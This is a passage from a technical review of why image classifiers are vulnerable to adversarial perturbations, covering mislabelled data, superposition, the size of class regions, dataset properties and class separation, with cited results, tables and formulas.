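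The remedy recovers about eight percentage points at the end of training, so memorisation of this kind does reduce robustness. But the network still misclassifies about half of the test images under attack.

Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks, which resist memorising mislabelled images, also fail to fit rare but correctly labelled ones, such as an unusual kind of dog. A rare dog can be hard for a learning algorithm to distinguish from a cat mislabelled "dog". Ordinary networks memorise both, and do better on similar rare images in the test set.

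### How much vulnerability wrong labels can explain

Wrong labels can account for almost all of the vulnerability in an artificial case such as the black and white squares, but human labelling errors seem to account for very little of it on CIFAR-10. Raising the share of images mislabelled in this way to about 9% hardly changed robustness, so the fewer errors in the original dataset probably don't explain why ordinary networks fail on nearly every image at 8/255. Sanyal and colleagues likewise report that removing noisy labels is not enough to make a network robust. They suggest that the representation a network learns is a second cause, and they found that training with finer class labels improved robustness.

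This mechanism operates only when some training labels are wrong and the model fits them. It also cannot explain the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, because a perturbation that exploited only a memorised error would not train a new network to recognise deer. How easily networks separate classes with clean labels is a separate question, and the answer depends on the dataset.

The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) infers that memorisation is not the source of adversarial vulnerability because non-robust features are. This assumes that vulnerability has only one source, but classifiers trained on Nakkiran's squares are vulnerable even though the squares have no non-robust features.

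## Two proposals for a single underlying cause

Wrong labels can harm only a network that fits them, but two other proposals rest on properties that almost every trained network may share. Either could therefore, in principle, explain adversarial examples in general. The first property is superposition, which means that the directions a network uses to encode its features overlap. The second is the enormous size of the regions of image space that a network assigns to each class.

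### How small overlaps add up

Suppose a layer encodes each feature i as a direction vᵢ of length 1. If the features are active by amounts aᵢ, the layer's activation is h = Σ aᵢvᵢ. The next layer can read feature j by taking the dot product of h with vⱼ:

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ over i ≠ j of aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

The first term is the feature's own activation, and the sum is interference from the other features. The interference vanishes if all the directions are at right angles to each other, but m dimensions allow at most m such directions.

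Suppose 100 other features each have a dot product of 0.1 with the feature for "dog". A photograph that fully activates three of them adds 0.3 to the "dog" reading, and the network can learn a negative bias that cancels this. An attacker who activates all 100 to only 0.1 each adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, as much as a real dog would.

The norm determines how much the overlaps help the attacker. If no feature may change by more than 0.1, a direct attack on the "dog" feature adds 0.1, and an attack that also uses the overlaps adds 1.1. If the Euclidean length of the whole change may not exceed 0.1, the direct attack still adds 0.1, but the best combined attack adds only 0.14. These limits apply to changes in features, and the earlier layers determine how changes to pixels produce them.

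The argument comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. Without superposition, the weights that connect the inputs to the first output are (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, they look more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …) for some small ε, and an attacker can exploit every ε. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

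A short calculation makes this link plausible. If k directions of length 1 are spread evenly through m dimensions, the squared dot products of any one direction with all k, itself included, add up to k/m. For 100 features in 20 dimensions the sum is 5, so an attacker with a fixed ℓ2 budget on the features can make the squared error in one reading five times as large as it could be without overlap.

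Elhage and colleagues note that this weakness may persist even with unlimited training data, so their explanation differs from the one based on too little data. They hesitate to say how much superposition matters in practice, because there are compelling theories of adversarial examples that don't involve it.

### Changing superposition in toy networks

Gorton and Lewis studied the question using a network that compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions. It computes h = Wx and reconstructs the input as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. They measured superposition as the sum of the squared weights in W divided by 20. The network gives each feature it represents a vector of length about 1, so this measure is roughly the number of represented features per dimension.

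They varied superposition by changing how often features were active. Features that are rarely active seldom interfere with each other, so a network can represent more of them. They trained 30 networks on data in which between 10% and 100% of the features were active in a typical input, and attacked each network with an ℓ2 budget of 10% of the average input length. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features formed pairs that pointed in opposite directions.

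The intervention changed the inputs as well as the network, so either could have produced the effect. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in inputs should have hidden the effect rather than created it, because inactive features leave more of the network's outputs at zero, where small changes make no difference.

Gorton and Lewis also ran the experiment in the other direction. Adversarial training on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs lowered both vulnerability and superposition, but the trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict. They conjecture that some arrangements of features are more vulnerable than others, even with the same amount of superposition. In a brief earlier test, Elhage and colleagues had needed attacks of 80% of the input length to eliminate superposition.

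This measure could mislead because adversarial training favors smaller weights, and halving every weight in W would cut the measure to a quarter without changing the angle between any two features. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, avoided this problem by counting the features whose weights had fallen almost to zero. Adversarially trained networks had more of these features than ordinarily trained networks of the same size, at all four sparsity levels tested.

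Elimadi then multiplied 30 of the features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2 to imitate robust and non-robust features. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak ones at every sparsity level, while ordinary training kept all of them at the two highest levels. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training discards non-robust features and thereby reduces superposition.

However, the design nearly guaranteed this outcome. The attack budget is about 1, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. The attacker can easily overwrite such a feature, so the network gains little by keeping it, whether or not it overlaps with other features. If Elimadi's account is right, lower superposition may be a side effect of adversarial training rather than the reason the networks became robust.

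### Predicting an attack from the arrangement of features

Stevinson and colleagues devised a task in which they could work out the correct answer after any attack. Each input lists amounts of evidence for several classes, and the class with the most evidence is correct. A linear network compresses the input x into m dimensions, h = Wₑx, and gives class c the score w_c · h.

A network that represents three classes in two dimensions might give them the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1)/√2. Suppose an input has evidence of 0.5 for class 1, 0.6 for class 2 and none for class 3. The network scores class 1 at 0.5 and class 2 at 0.6, and correctly answers "class 2". An attacker then raises the evidence for class 3 to 0.1. Because class 3's direction overlaps positively with class 1's and negatively with class 2's, the score for class 1 rises to 0.57 and the score for class 2 falls to 0.53.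 The network switches to class 1, although class 2 still has the most evidence.

In general, an attacker who wants to move an input from class s to class t needs to raise (w_t − w_s) · h. A perturbation δ changes this quantity by (w_t − w_s) · Wₑδ. Among all perturbations of the same ℓ2 length, the change is greatest when

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ (w_t − w_s)

Each input value therefore changes in proportion to the overlap between its direction and the difference between the two class directions. In the example, the best attack changes the evidence for the three classes in the ratio 1 : −1 : 1.41, so the evidence for class 3 changes most, even though that class seems irrelevant.

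PGD found nearly the same perturbation as the formula. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 in 10 and 0.92 with 90 in 30. This agreement is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks, because the formula in a linear network is the gradient of the difference between two scores. PGD follows gradients, so the two should agree whether or not the features overlap. Attacks that use only the network's outputs are a more independent check. In the 90-class network, an attack that estimates the gradient from those outputs reached a similarity of 0.79, and a random search reached 0.55.

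Varying the number of classes and dimensions separately gives better evidence. The table shows robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2.

| Width of the network | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Adding classes also makes the task harder, because more incorrect classes come close to the correct one. But in the table, robust accuracy rises from 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions to 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions. Crowding can explain this increase, which is the opposite of what adding classes alone would produce.

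Stevinson and colleagues also offer one of several proposed explanations for why attacks transfer between networks. Rotating all the directions together leaves every dot product unchanged, so two networks with the same arrangement of features have the same best attacks. They controlled the arrangement through the training data. When the classes were independent, separately trained networks arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the classes occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. When each class tended to occur with its neighbours in a ring, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

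An attack that exploits an arrangement shared between networks would transfer between them, like a non-robust feature, while one that exploits an arrangement peculiar to one network would not, like an adversarial bug. Superposition could therefore produce both kinds of transfer behaviour. A relabelling experiment on these toy networks could test whether it also produces the difference in what a new network can learn from bugs and non-robust features.

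### Superposition in image networks

The true features of a real image network are unknown, so Gorton and Lewis relied on sparse autoencoders. These are auxiliary networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of candidate features, using only a few at a time. Gorton and Lewis trained them on four versions of ResNet-18, one trained normally and three trained adversarially with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. When the autoencoders used the same number of features, they rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

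Gorton and Lewis interpret the lower error as a sign of less superposition, and could think of no other explanation. But the activations of robust networks may vary in fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct even if the networks' features overlapped just as much.

PGD raised the average number of active features in the network's last stage from 126 to 351, as expected if attacks work through many features at once. A one-step attack raised it only to 128. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs might use extra features for any unusual image, so random perturbations of the same size would have been a useful control.

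Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can have the opposite effect. They also used sparse autoencoders, but counted "effective features". If pᵢ is feature i's share of a layer's total activation, the count is

F = exp( −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

Four equally active features give F = 4. If one feature has 97% of the activation and three others have 1% each, F is about 1.2. The paper's measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons.

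In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced the number of features by up to half in the early layers and increased it up to fourfold in the deep ones. Across several datasets and architectures, small networks on hard tasks tended to lose features, while large networks on easy tasks tended to gain them. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attacks.

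These results contradict the simple prediction that robustness always requires less superposition. They are weaker evidence against the idea that interference causes vulnerability. Bereska and colleagues report changes relative to each network's starting number of features, but features must overlap only when they outnumber the neurons. The feature count also depends on the quality of the autoencoder and does not measure the angles between features. Bereska and colleagues leave the causal question open.

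Stevinson and colleagues came closer to an intervention. They placed a narrow layer just before the output of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches. They trained it on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and varied the layer's width from 2 to 10 dimensions. Each attack changed an image's classification from one class to another, and they compared its effect on the other eight classes with the effect predicted from the overlaps between class directions. For example, one attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship".

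| Width of the narrow layer | Match with predicted pattern (correlation) | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The attacks followed the predicted pattern closely when the layer was narrow. This is partly unsurprising, since an attack in two dimensions has little freedom to do anything else. Similar trends appeared on three other image datasets and with two other architectures. Penalising large weights more heavily produced the same effect without a narrow layer. It lowered the number of dimensions the representation effectively used from 29 to 6, and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

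However, widening the layer barely changed the network's accuracy under attack, even though the average overlap between class directions fell from 0.61 to 0.12. Of the images that the network classified correctly before the attack, it still classified about 20% correctly under attack at width 2 and 15% at width 10.

Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity. As the layer widened, accuracy on images with ordinary damage, such as blur, rose from 50.2% to 77.2%, but accuracy under attack did not rise with it. The figures also count against superposition as the primary cause, because reducing overlap in the last layer changed the form of the attacks without making the network more robust. Overlap in earlier layers, which the experiment did not control, may still be responsible.

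The toy networks support Stevinson and colleagues' claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability. The evidence from image networks does not fully support Gorton and Lewis's suggestion that superposition is a primary cause. Superposition cannot be the only cause, because some models with no hidden layer are also vulnerable.

### Measuring the size of a class region

Salvatore and colleagues study the space of images instead of the network's internal representation. They count an image as part of a network's perceptual manifold for "cat" if the network gives it a "cat" probability above 0.9. To sample this set, they start from random noise and change it in small steps that raise the log-probability of "cat", clipping pixel values to the range 0 to 1 after each step. They stop when the probability passes 0.9, and repeat the process up to a million times for each class.

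They then measure how many dimensions the resulting images fill. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the images along their principal axes, the participation ratio is

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

The participation ratio, one estimate of the dimension of a set of images, is 3 when the images vary equally in three directions and not at all in others. The ratio falls when a few directions dominate. For example, images with a variance of 1 in 3,000 directions and 300 in ten others have a participation ratio of only about 40. A second estimate compares each image's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which become more similar as the dimension rises. For large regions, this estimate is only a lower bound, because an accurate one would need exponentially many samples.

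For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with no robust accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072, and the neighbour estimate was at least 500. Photographs of a single class gave about 10 and 20 on the same two measures. On ImageNet, an ordinary network's regions filled more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, while the photographs gave about 20. Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, a network that matches images with text. The region for a string of random letters had about as many dimensions as the one for "a photo of a bedroom".

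The figure of 3,060 partly reflects the sampling method. A million images of pure noise, before any search for a cat, would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, so the search evidently left the spread of the starting noise almost intact. This means that the network can classify nearly any noise image as a cat after a suitable change, which is remarkable, but also that the measured dimension depends heavily on how far the search has to move each image.

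For any network whose output varies continuously, the region also has all 3,072 dimensions in the strict sense, because an image with a "cat" probability of 0.95 will stay above 0.9 under any sufficiently small change in any direction. The participation ratio therefore describes how evenly the samples spread, and a robust network can have a low ratio without its regions being thin.

The comparison with human perception is also uneven, because people recognise cats in drawings and through a lot of noise, while the figures of 10 and 20 come only from photographs in a dataset.

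### The distance to a large region

To connect the size of a region with vulnerability, Salvatore and colleagues replace it with an ellipsoid that extends in d of the D dimensions of image space. The average squared distance from a random image to this ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max( 0, √(d/6) − R )²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 averages 1/6, so every dimension in which the ellipsoid does not extend adds 1/6. The other term is the distance that remains within the d dimensions, if the image lies outside the ellipsoid there.

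They spread the radii evenly between 6 and 30 so that an ellipsoid in all 3,072 dimensions has roughly the estimated volume of an ordinary network's region. The mean squared radius is (6² + 6·30 + 30²)/3 = 372, so R is about 19.3.

| Dimensions of the ellipsoid | Missing dimensions | Remaining distance | Total squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 508.7 | 0 | 509 |
| 3,060 | 2.0 | 10.9 | 13 |

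Salvatore and colleagues report a squared distance of about 50 for an ellipsoid that extends in every dimension, well above the formula's result. The formula treats the ellipsoid as a sphere of radius R, but a random image lies outside it mainly along the short axes. An exact calculation for these radii gives about 52, still a large drop from 509.

The number of dimensions has this effect only because the ellipsoid is also wide, so size matters at least as much as dimension. The squared distance from a random image to a ball of radius 1 that extends in all 3,072 dimensions is about 468, hardly less than the squared distance to the 20-dimensional ellipsoid.

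The model also doesn't explain real attacks. A squared distance of 52 corresponds to a distance of 7.2, but an attack at 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by at most 1.74. Actual class regions must come much closer to images than this ellipsoid does, and their dimension alone doesn't explain why.

### Two predictions tested on 18 networks

If large regions cause vulnerability, more robust networks should have class regions of lower dimension, and random images should lie farther from those regions. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. The networks' robust accuracy at 8/255 ranged from 0% to more than 70%.

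Both predictions held. The average participation ratio fell from about 3,060 in the ordinary network to about 250 in the most robust ones, still far above the 10 for photographs. The squared distance the search travelled from random noise rose from near zero to about 600. Robust networks on ImageNet showed the same trends.

The samples also changed. In one network with 71.1% robust accuracy, the search turned noise into recognisable pictures of a deer, a dog and a horse. The participation ratios of these three classes were 80, 133 and 140. In a network with 43.2% robust accuracy, every class had a ratio of at least 1,397, and the samples still looked like noise to a person.

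The two predictions are less independent than they appear, because the method alone would produce some relation between distance and dimension. A search that moves only a short way from the noise keeps most of the noise's spread and therefore finds a high dimension, while one that has to make large, structured changes finds a lower dimension.

The cut-off of 0.9 is also a problem because it is much harder for the robust networks to reach. Ordinary networks often give correct answers a probability above 95%, while the robust ones typically give them 60–70%. Doubling all of a network's class scores before converting them to probabilities would make it more confident without changing any of its answers. Its regions above 0.9 would grow, but its robust accuracy would stay the same. Repeating the comparison with a cut-off matched to each network's usual confidence would show how much the choice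 of cut-off affects the result.

An earlier study, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022), suggests the opposite. It searched random flat slices of image space for images that a network confidently assigns to a class. The more dimensions a class region has, the fewer a slice should need to intersect it. By this estimate, well-performing, robust models have class regions of higher dimension than inferior models. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because their methods differ and "robust" can refer to more than resistance to attack. Whether robust models have higher- or lower-dimensional class regions may depend on how researchers measure dimension.

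The evidence from the 18 networks is also correlational. The networks differ in architecture and training, and adversarial training could shrink class regions and improve robustness without one causing the other. A direct test would be to shrink the regions another way, such as by training a network to give low confidence to noise, and then attack the network.

### Whether these are causes, and whether both could hold

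The explanation that class regions are too large nearly restates the problem, because a network is vulnerable to targeted attacks when most images lie near the regions of other classes. But it also covers inputs far from photographs, and a network could be fragile around photographs and still assign noise to no class. The results show that ordinary networks readily assign inputs to classes everywhere, and that robust networks do so less readily, even far from their training images.

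The account also fails as a general rule. A counterexample is a classifier that separates Nakkiran's black and white squares by overall brightness alone. This classifier withstands very large perturbations of the squares. But almost any noise image enters the "white" region when it is moderately brightened, and the brightened images vary nearly as much as the original noise, so the region would have close to the maximum participation ratio. A large region causes vulnerability only if it comes close to the images that the model is meant to classify.

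Superposition is a better candidate for a cause, because experimenters can define and change it without first measuring vulnerability. They have done this in toy networks, but the claim is harder to test in image networks because, without an independent way to identify features, one could describe almost any unwanted response to a combination of pixels as interference.

The two accounts can both be true. Overlap allows many combinations of features to raise the same class score, so it may be one reason that class regions are so large. Other causes are possible, since the brightness classifier has large regions without superposition. The accounts are harder to reconcile on the effects of adversarial training. A network that drops features responds to fewer directions in image space, which by itself should make its class regions extend further, but Salvatore and colleagues find a lower dimension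 in robust networks. A few directions with a very large spread could lower the participation ratio even if the regions remained wide in many others.

The vision transformers of Stevinson and colleagues would allow a direct comparison of the two proposals. Widening the narrow layer reduced the overlap between class directions there but left accuracy under attack almost unchanged. If the size of the class regions determines vulnerability, that size should also have stayed nearly the same. If the regions shrank along with the overlap, neither that overlap nor the regions' size could explain why the networks remained so easy to fool.

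## How vulnerability depends on the dataset

Overlapping features and oversized class regions are properties of a trained network, but network design and training alone don't seem to produce them, because vulnerability also varies with the dataset. Adversarially trained networks can classify about 95% of MNIST digits correctly under ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.3, but fewer than half of CIFAR-10 photographs under attacks of size 8/255, which are almost ten times smaller.

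### Changing pixel values without changing the pictures

Digits and photographs differ in many ways at once. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, isolated one difference. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, while CIFAR-10 has many intermediate values. They made MNIST more like photographs by smoothing it, replacing each pixel with the average of its neighbourhood wherever that average was brighter. They made CIFAR-10 more like MNIST by saturating it, which changes each value x to

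sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p) / 2 + 1/2

At p = 2 the image stays the same. Larger values of p push every pixel towards 0 or 1, and an infinite p leaves only 0s and 1s. People can still recognise the pictures, although extreme saturation removes some detail.

They trained new networks on each version and tested them on the same version, so no network had to classify an unfamiliar kind of image. The attacks used ℓ∞ budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

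| Version | Ordinary training, no attack | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, only 0s and 1s | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, most smoothed | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
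| CIFAR-10, p = 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10, only 0s and 1s | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Between p = 1 and p = 8, ordinary accuracy barely changes, while robust accuracy more than doubles. Models can even be more robust on a harder task. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, ordinary training gave 92.7% accuracy and adversarial training gave 65.3% accuracy under attack. When Ding and colleagues reduced the pictures to outlines, ordinary accuracy fell to 88.3% and robust accuracy rose to 86.6%.

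A reversible change to the data need not reduce accuracy, because a classifier can undo the change first, but it can reduce robustness by altering distances while the attacker's budget stays fixed. Ding and colleagues illustrate this with inputs spread evenly over all possible images. Suppose the label depends only on whether the first of an image's 3,072 values exceeds 0.5. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 per value can then reverse the correct rule's output on about 6% of inputs. If the label instead depends on whether the sum of all the values exceeds 1,536, the sum is typically within about 16 of that threshold, and the attacker can move it by 96. Almost every input is then vulnerable, although both rules are perfectly accurate.

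Saturation has a similar effect that makes attacks harder. At saturation level p = 8, pixel values of 0.50 and 0.53 move about 0.25 apart, eight times the perturbation budget of 8/255. When every value is 0 or 1, a network can remove any perturbation of that size by rounding its input.

Ding and colleagues tested two other explanations. The first is that saturation leaves the attacker less room, because pixels at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction. But letting attacks go past those limits lowered robust accuracy on fully saturated CIFAR-10 only from 79.7% to 79.4%. The second is that saturation moves the classes farther apart, and robust accuracy did tend to rise with that distance. But when they lowered the contrast of black-and-white MNIST until its classes were as close together as those of a smoothed version, robust accuracy was 98.6% on the low-contrast digits and 91.3% on the smoothed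 ones. The low-contrast digits still have only two pixel values, about 0.82 apart, so a network can round each pixel to the nearer value.

### More pixels in the same picture

The concentration-of-measure explanation predicts that images with more pixels should be easier to attack. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, consider images made of n numbers between 0 and 1, and any class to which the classifier assigns no more than half of the space. With a correction that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made to the exponent, the theorem states that a random image from this class is misclassified, or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε, with probability at least

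1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

U is the class's maximum density, on a scale where a uniform distribution over the whole space has density 1. The number n does not appear, so a fixed ε works at any resolution. The mean squared change per pixel value is ε²/n, so it shrinks as n grows.

The guarantee is strong only if U is small. Ten equal classes that together fill the space evenly would each have U = 10. For that case, Ding and colleagues use a sharper inequality to show that at least 94% of images are either already misclassified or can be attacked with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. A class packed into a tiny part of the space has a very large U, so the theorem may guarantee nothing about it.

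Shafahi and colleagues tested the role of dimension by replacing each MNIST pixel with a block of b × b identical pixels. Ordinary networks became much easier to fool as the images grew. But the task is the same at every size, and they prove that the best achievable robustness is also the same if the ℓ2 budget grows from ε to bε to match the larger images. The duplicated pixels raise U just enough to cancel the effect of the extra dimensions. For adversarially trained networks, doubling the image's width doubled the perturbation needed to fool them, as this result predicts.

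Shafahi and colleagues then compared 56 × 56 images of digits, which have 3,136 values, with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072. Classifiers were far more vulnerable on CIFAR-10, with or without adversarial training. The researchers conclude that the complexity of the images matters more than the number of dimensions.

Sharper photographs contain more detail, unlike images enlarged by duplicating pixels, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues started from large images and shrank them to widths of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels. The three tasks were to identify vegetable seeds (15 kinds), dishes (30 kinds) and the AI generator that had made a picture (ten generators). They trained 192 networks, using four architectures with and without defences, and measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed for 90% of attacks to succeed. The table shows the most robust network at the smallest and largest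 sizes, with the change also converted to an ℓ2 norm.

| Task | Squared change, 64 × 64 | Squared change, 400 × 400 | ℓ2 norm, 64 × 64 | ℓ2 norm, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 0.00067 | 0.000043 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Dishes | 0.00032 | 0.000057 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI generators | 0.000071 | 0.0000031 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Attacks became easier on the larger images in that each pixel had to change less. The squared change per pixel fell about 15-fold for seeds, 6-fold for dishes and 23-fold for generators. But the total ℓ2 norm rose in all three cases, so an attacker with a fixed ℓ2 budget would have found these networks harder to fool on the larger images. If the extra pixels had only duplicated existing ones, the best achievable robustness per pixel would have stayed the same. If a fixed ℓ2 norm had been enough at every size, as it is for evenly spread images, the squared change per pixel would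 have fallen 39-fold. The measured drops lie between these two cases.

### A correct prediction from a false assumption

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also measured how much of image space each class occupies. They fitted a box around the images of each class, aligned with the directions in which those images vary most, and wrote its volume as e^(−λn), which makes its typical width e^(−λ). For seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 in 32 × 32 images to 2.91 in 96 × 96 images, so the typical width shrank from 0.45 to 0.05. The other two datasets showed the same trend.

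A class confined to such a box has a U of at least e^(λn), so the theorem guarantees adversarial examples only if the mean squared change exceeds about λ/π. For 64 × 64 seeds, whose average λ is 1.82, this threshold is 0.58, but a mean squared change of 0.25 is enough to turn any picture uniformly grey. The guarantee is therefore useless for these images, even though attacks on them succeed with changes hundreds of times smaller.

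The concentration-of-measure explanation predicts this trend, but it assumes that classes are spread widely through image space, and these classes are not. Other mechanisms predict the same trend without that assumption. In the linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues, small changes to many inputs add up, so a network with more inputs is easier to fool. Sharper images also contain fine textures that a network can learn to rely on and an attacker can easily alter. This might explain why the effect was largest for identifying AI generators, a task that may depend on faint traces. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is geometry, the data or the design of the networks.

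The box measurement shows that the classes occupy very little space, but it does not establish how far apart they are. Each seed class had only 300 photographs, expanded to at least 30,000 with rotated, cropped and filtered copies. Neighbouring pixels in a sharp photograph are nearly equal, which makes the box thin in many directions whatever the class. The box around all the seed images together shrank almost as much as the boxes around individual classes, with λ rising from 0.43 to 2.31.

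### When a robust classifier can exist

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, prove that a robust classifier can exist only if some class is packed into a small volume. They call such data "concentrated", which is confusing, since concentration of measure causes trouble when data are spread out. Their theorem applies to data scaled to fit inside a ball of radius 1, away from its edge. If a classifier's error under ℓ2 attacks of size ε is at most δ, then at least one class has a set S that contains a share 1 − δ or more of its images and satisfies

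Vol(S) ≤ C · e^(−nε)

Here C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to the class.

Suppose the "cat" region is a ball of radius 1 and the attacker can move an image by up to 0.1. Only cat images within 0.9 of the centre are safe. In two dimensions, this inner disc has 81% of the area. In 100 dimensions, the inner ball has 0.003% of the volume, and in 3,072 dimensions it has a fraction of about 10^(−141). A classifier can protect most cat images only if most of them lie in the inner ball. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a standard result on volumes, extends the argument to regions of any shape.

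Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if each class is concentrated in a small region and these regions are far enough apart, except for a small overlap. Small volume alone isn't enough, because cats and dogs could be packed into the same region. In one of their examples, every coordinate lies between −1 and 1. Images of one class have a first coordinate very close to 0, and images of the other have a second coordinate very close to 0. The two thin slabs cross, but only images near the crossing are at risk. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.01, a suitable classifier fails on about 2% of images, in any number of dimensions.

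### The distance between real classes

Measurement can show whether real classes are far enough apart. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, computed the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest image of a different class. The table gives the smallest distances they found, excluding a handful of duplicated or very noisy images from SVHN and the restricted ImageNet.

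| Dataset | Between training images | From test to training images | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |

If two classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier with access to every possible member of each class can withstand any attack of size r by assigning each image to the nearest class. The attack moves an image at most r from its own class, so the image stays at least r from the other. By this reasoning, classes as far apart as those in CIFAR-10 would allow perfect accuracy under attacks of up to 0.106, more than three times the usual limit.

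However, no dataset contains every possible image of a cat, and the smallest distance between classes shrinks as a dataset grows. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reports a smallest distance of 0.27 for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 0.212 for the full training set. On GTS, a set of traffic-sign photographs, the smallest distance was only 0.07, just over twice the usual perturbation limit of 8/255.

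Separation also doesn't ensure that a new cat photograph is closer to the known cats than to the known dogs. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be far from every other class but even farther from the examples of its own. A classifier that compares new images with a finite training set can then be robust but still misclassify the image.

Yang and colleagues' training results show the same difficulty. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified about 93% of training images correctly under attack, but only 43.5% of test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap. Adding it to TRADES raised robust accuracy on test images from 48.6% to 52.3%. Yang and colleagues conclude that current training methods cause the loss of accuracy that usually comes with robustness, and that this loss is not inherent in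 the data.

### When the most accurate classifier is vulnerable

The most accurate classifier may be vulnerable even if a robust one exists. The Bayes-optimal classifier chooses the most probable class for every input, which gives the lowest possible error on unperturbed data. A made-up task illustrates how this classifier can be vulnerable. Each image is uniform grey with random noise added to its 3,072 values, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 in the first class and 0.02 in the second. The ℓ2 length of the noise is almost always close to 0.55 in the first class and 1.11 in the second, so the classes are easy to tell apart. The optimal threshold is about 0.75, which is nearer to the first class because its noise lengths vary less.

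With an ℓ2 budget of 0.24, an attacker can amplify the noise in almost any quiet image enough to cross this threshold. A classifier with a threshold of 0.83, halfway between the classes, withstands the same attack on almost every image and loses almost no accuracy. Above a budget of about 0.28, no classifier can protect both classes.

*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains that a classifier can be optimal on all the data and still have adversarial examples at inputs the data never include, because errors there do not affect its accuracy.

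Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, built realistic image datasets for which they could compute the optimal classifier. They proved that, under certain conditions, this classifier withstands attacks even in high dimensions. Convolutional networks trained on such data still learned vulnerable classifiers, but support vector machines with a radial basis function kernel, which score an image by its distance from training examples, consistently learned robust ones. Richardson and Weiss saw the same trend with real images. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had found a similar contrast on an easy two-class image task, where a linear support vector machine was accurate but fragile and one with a narrow radial kernel was accurate and robust. In these cases a robust classifier exists, and the learning method determines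 whether training produces it.

### Impossible, hard to learn, or merely permitted

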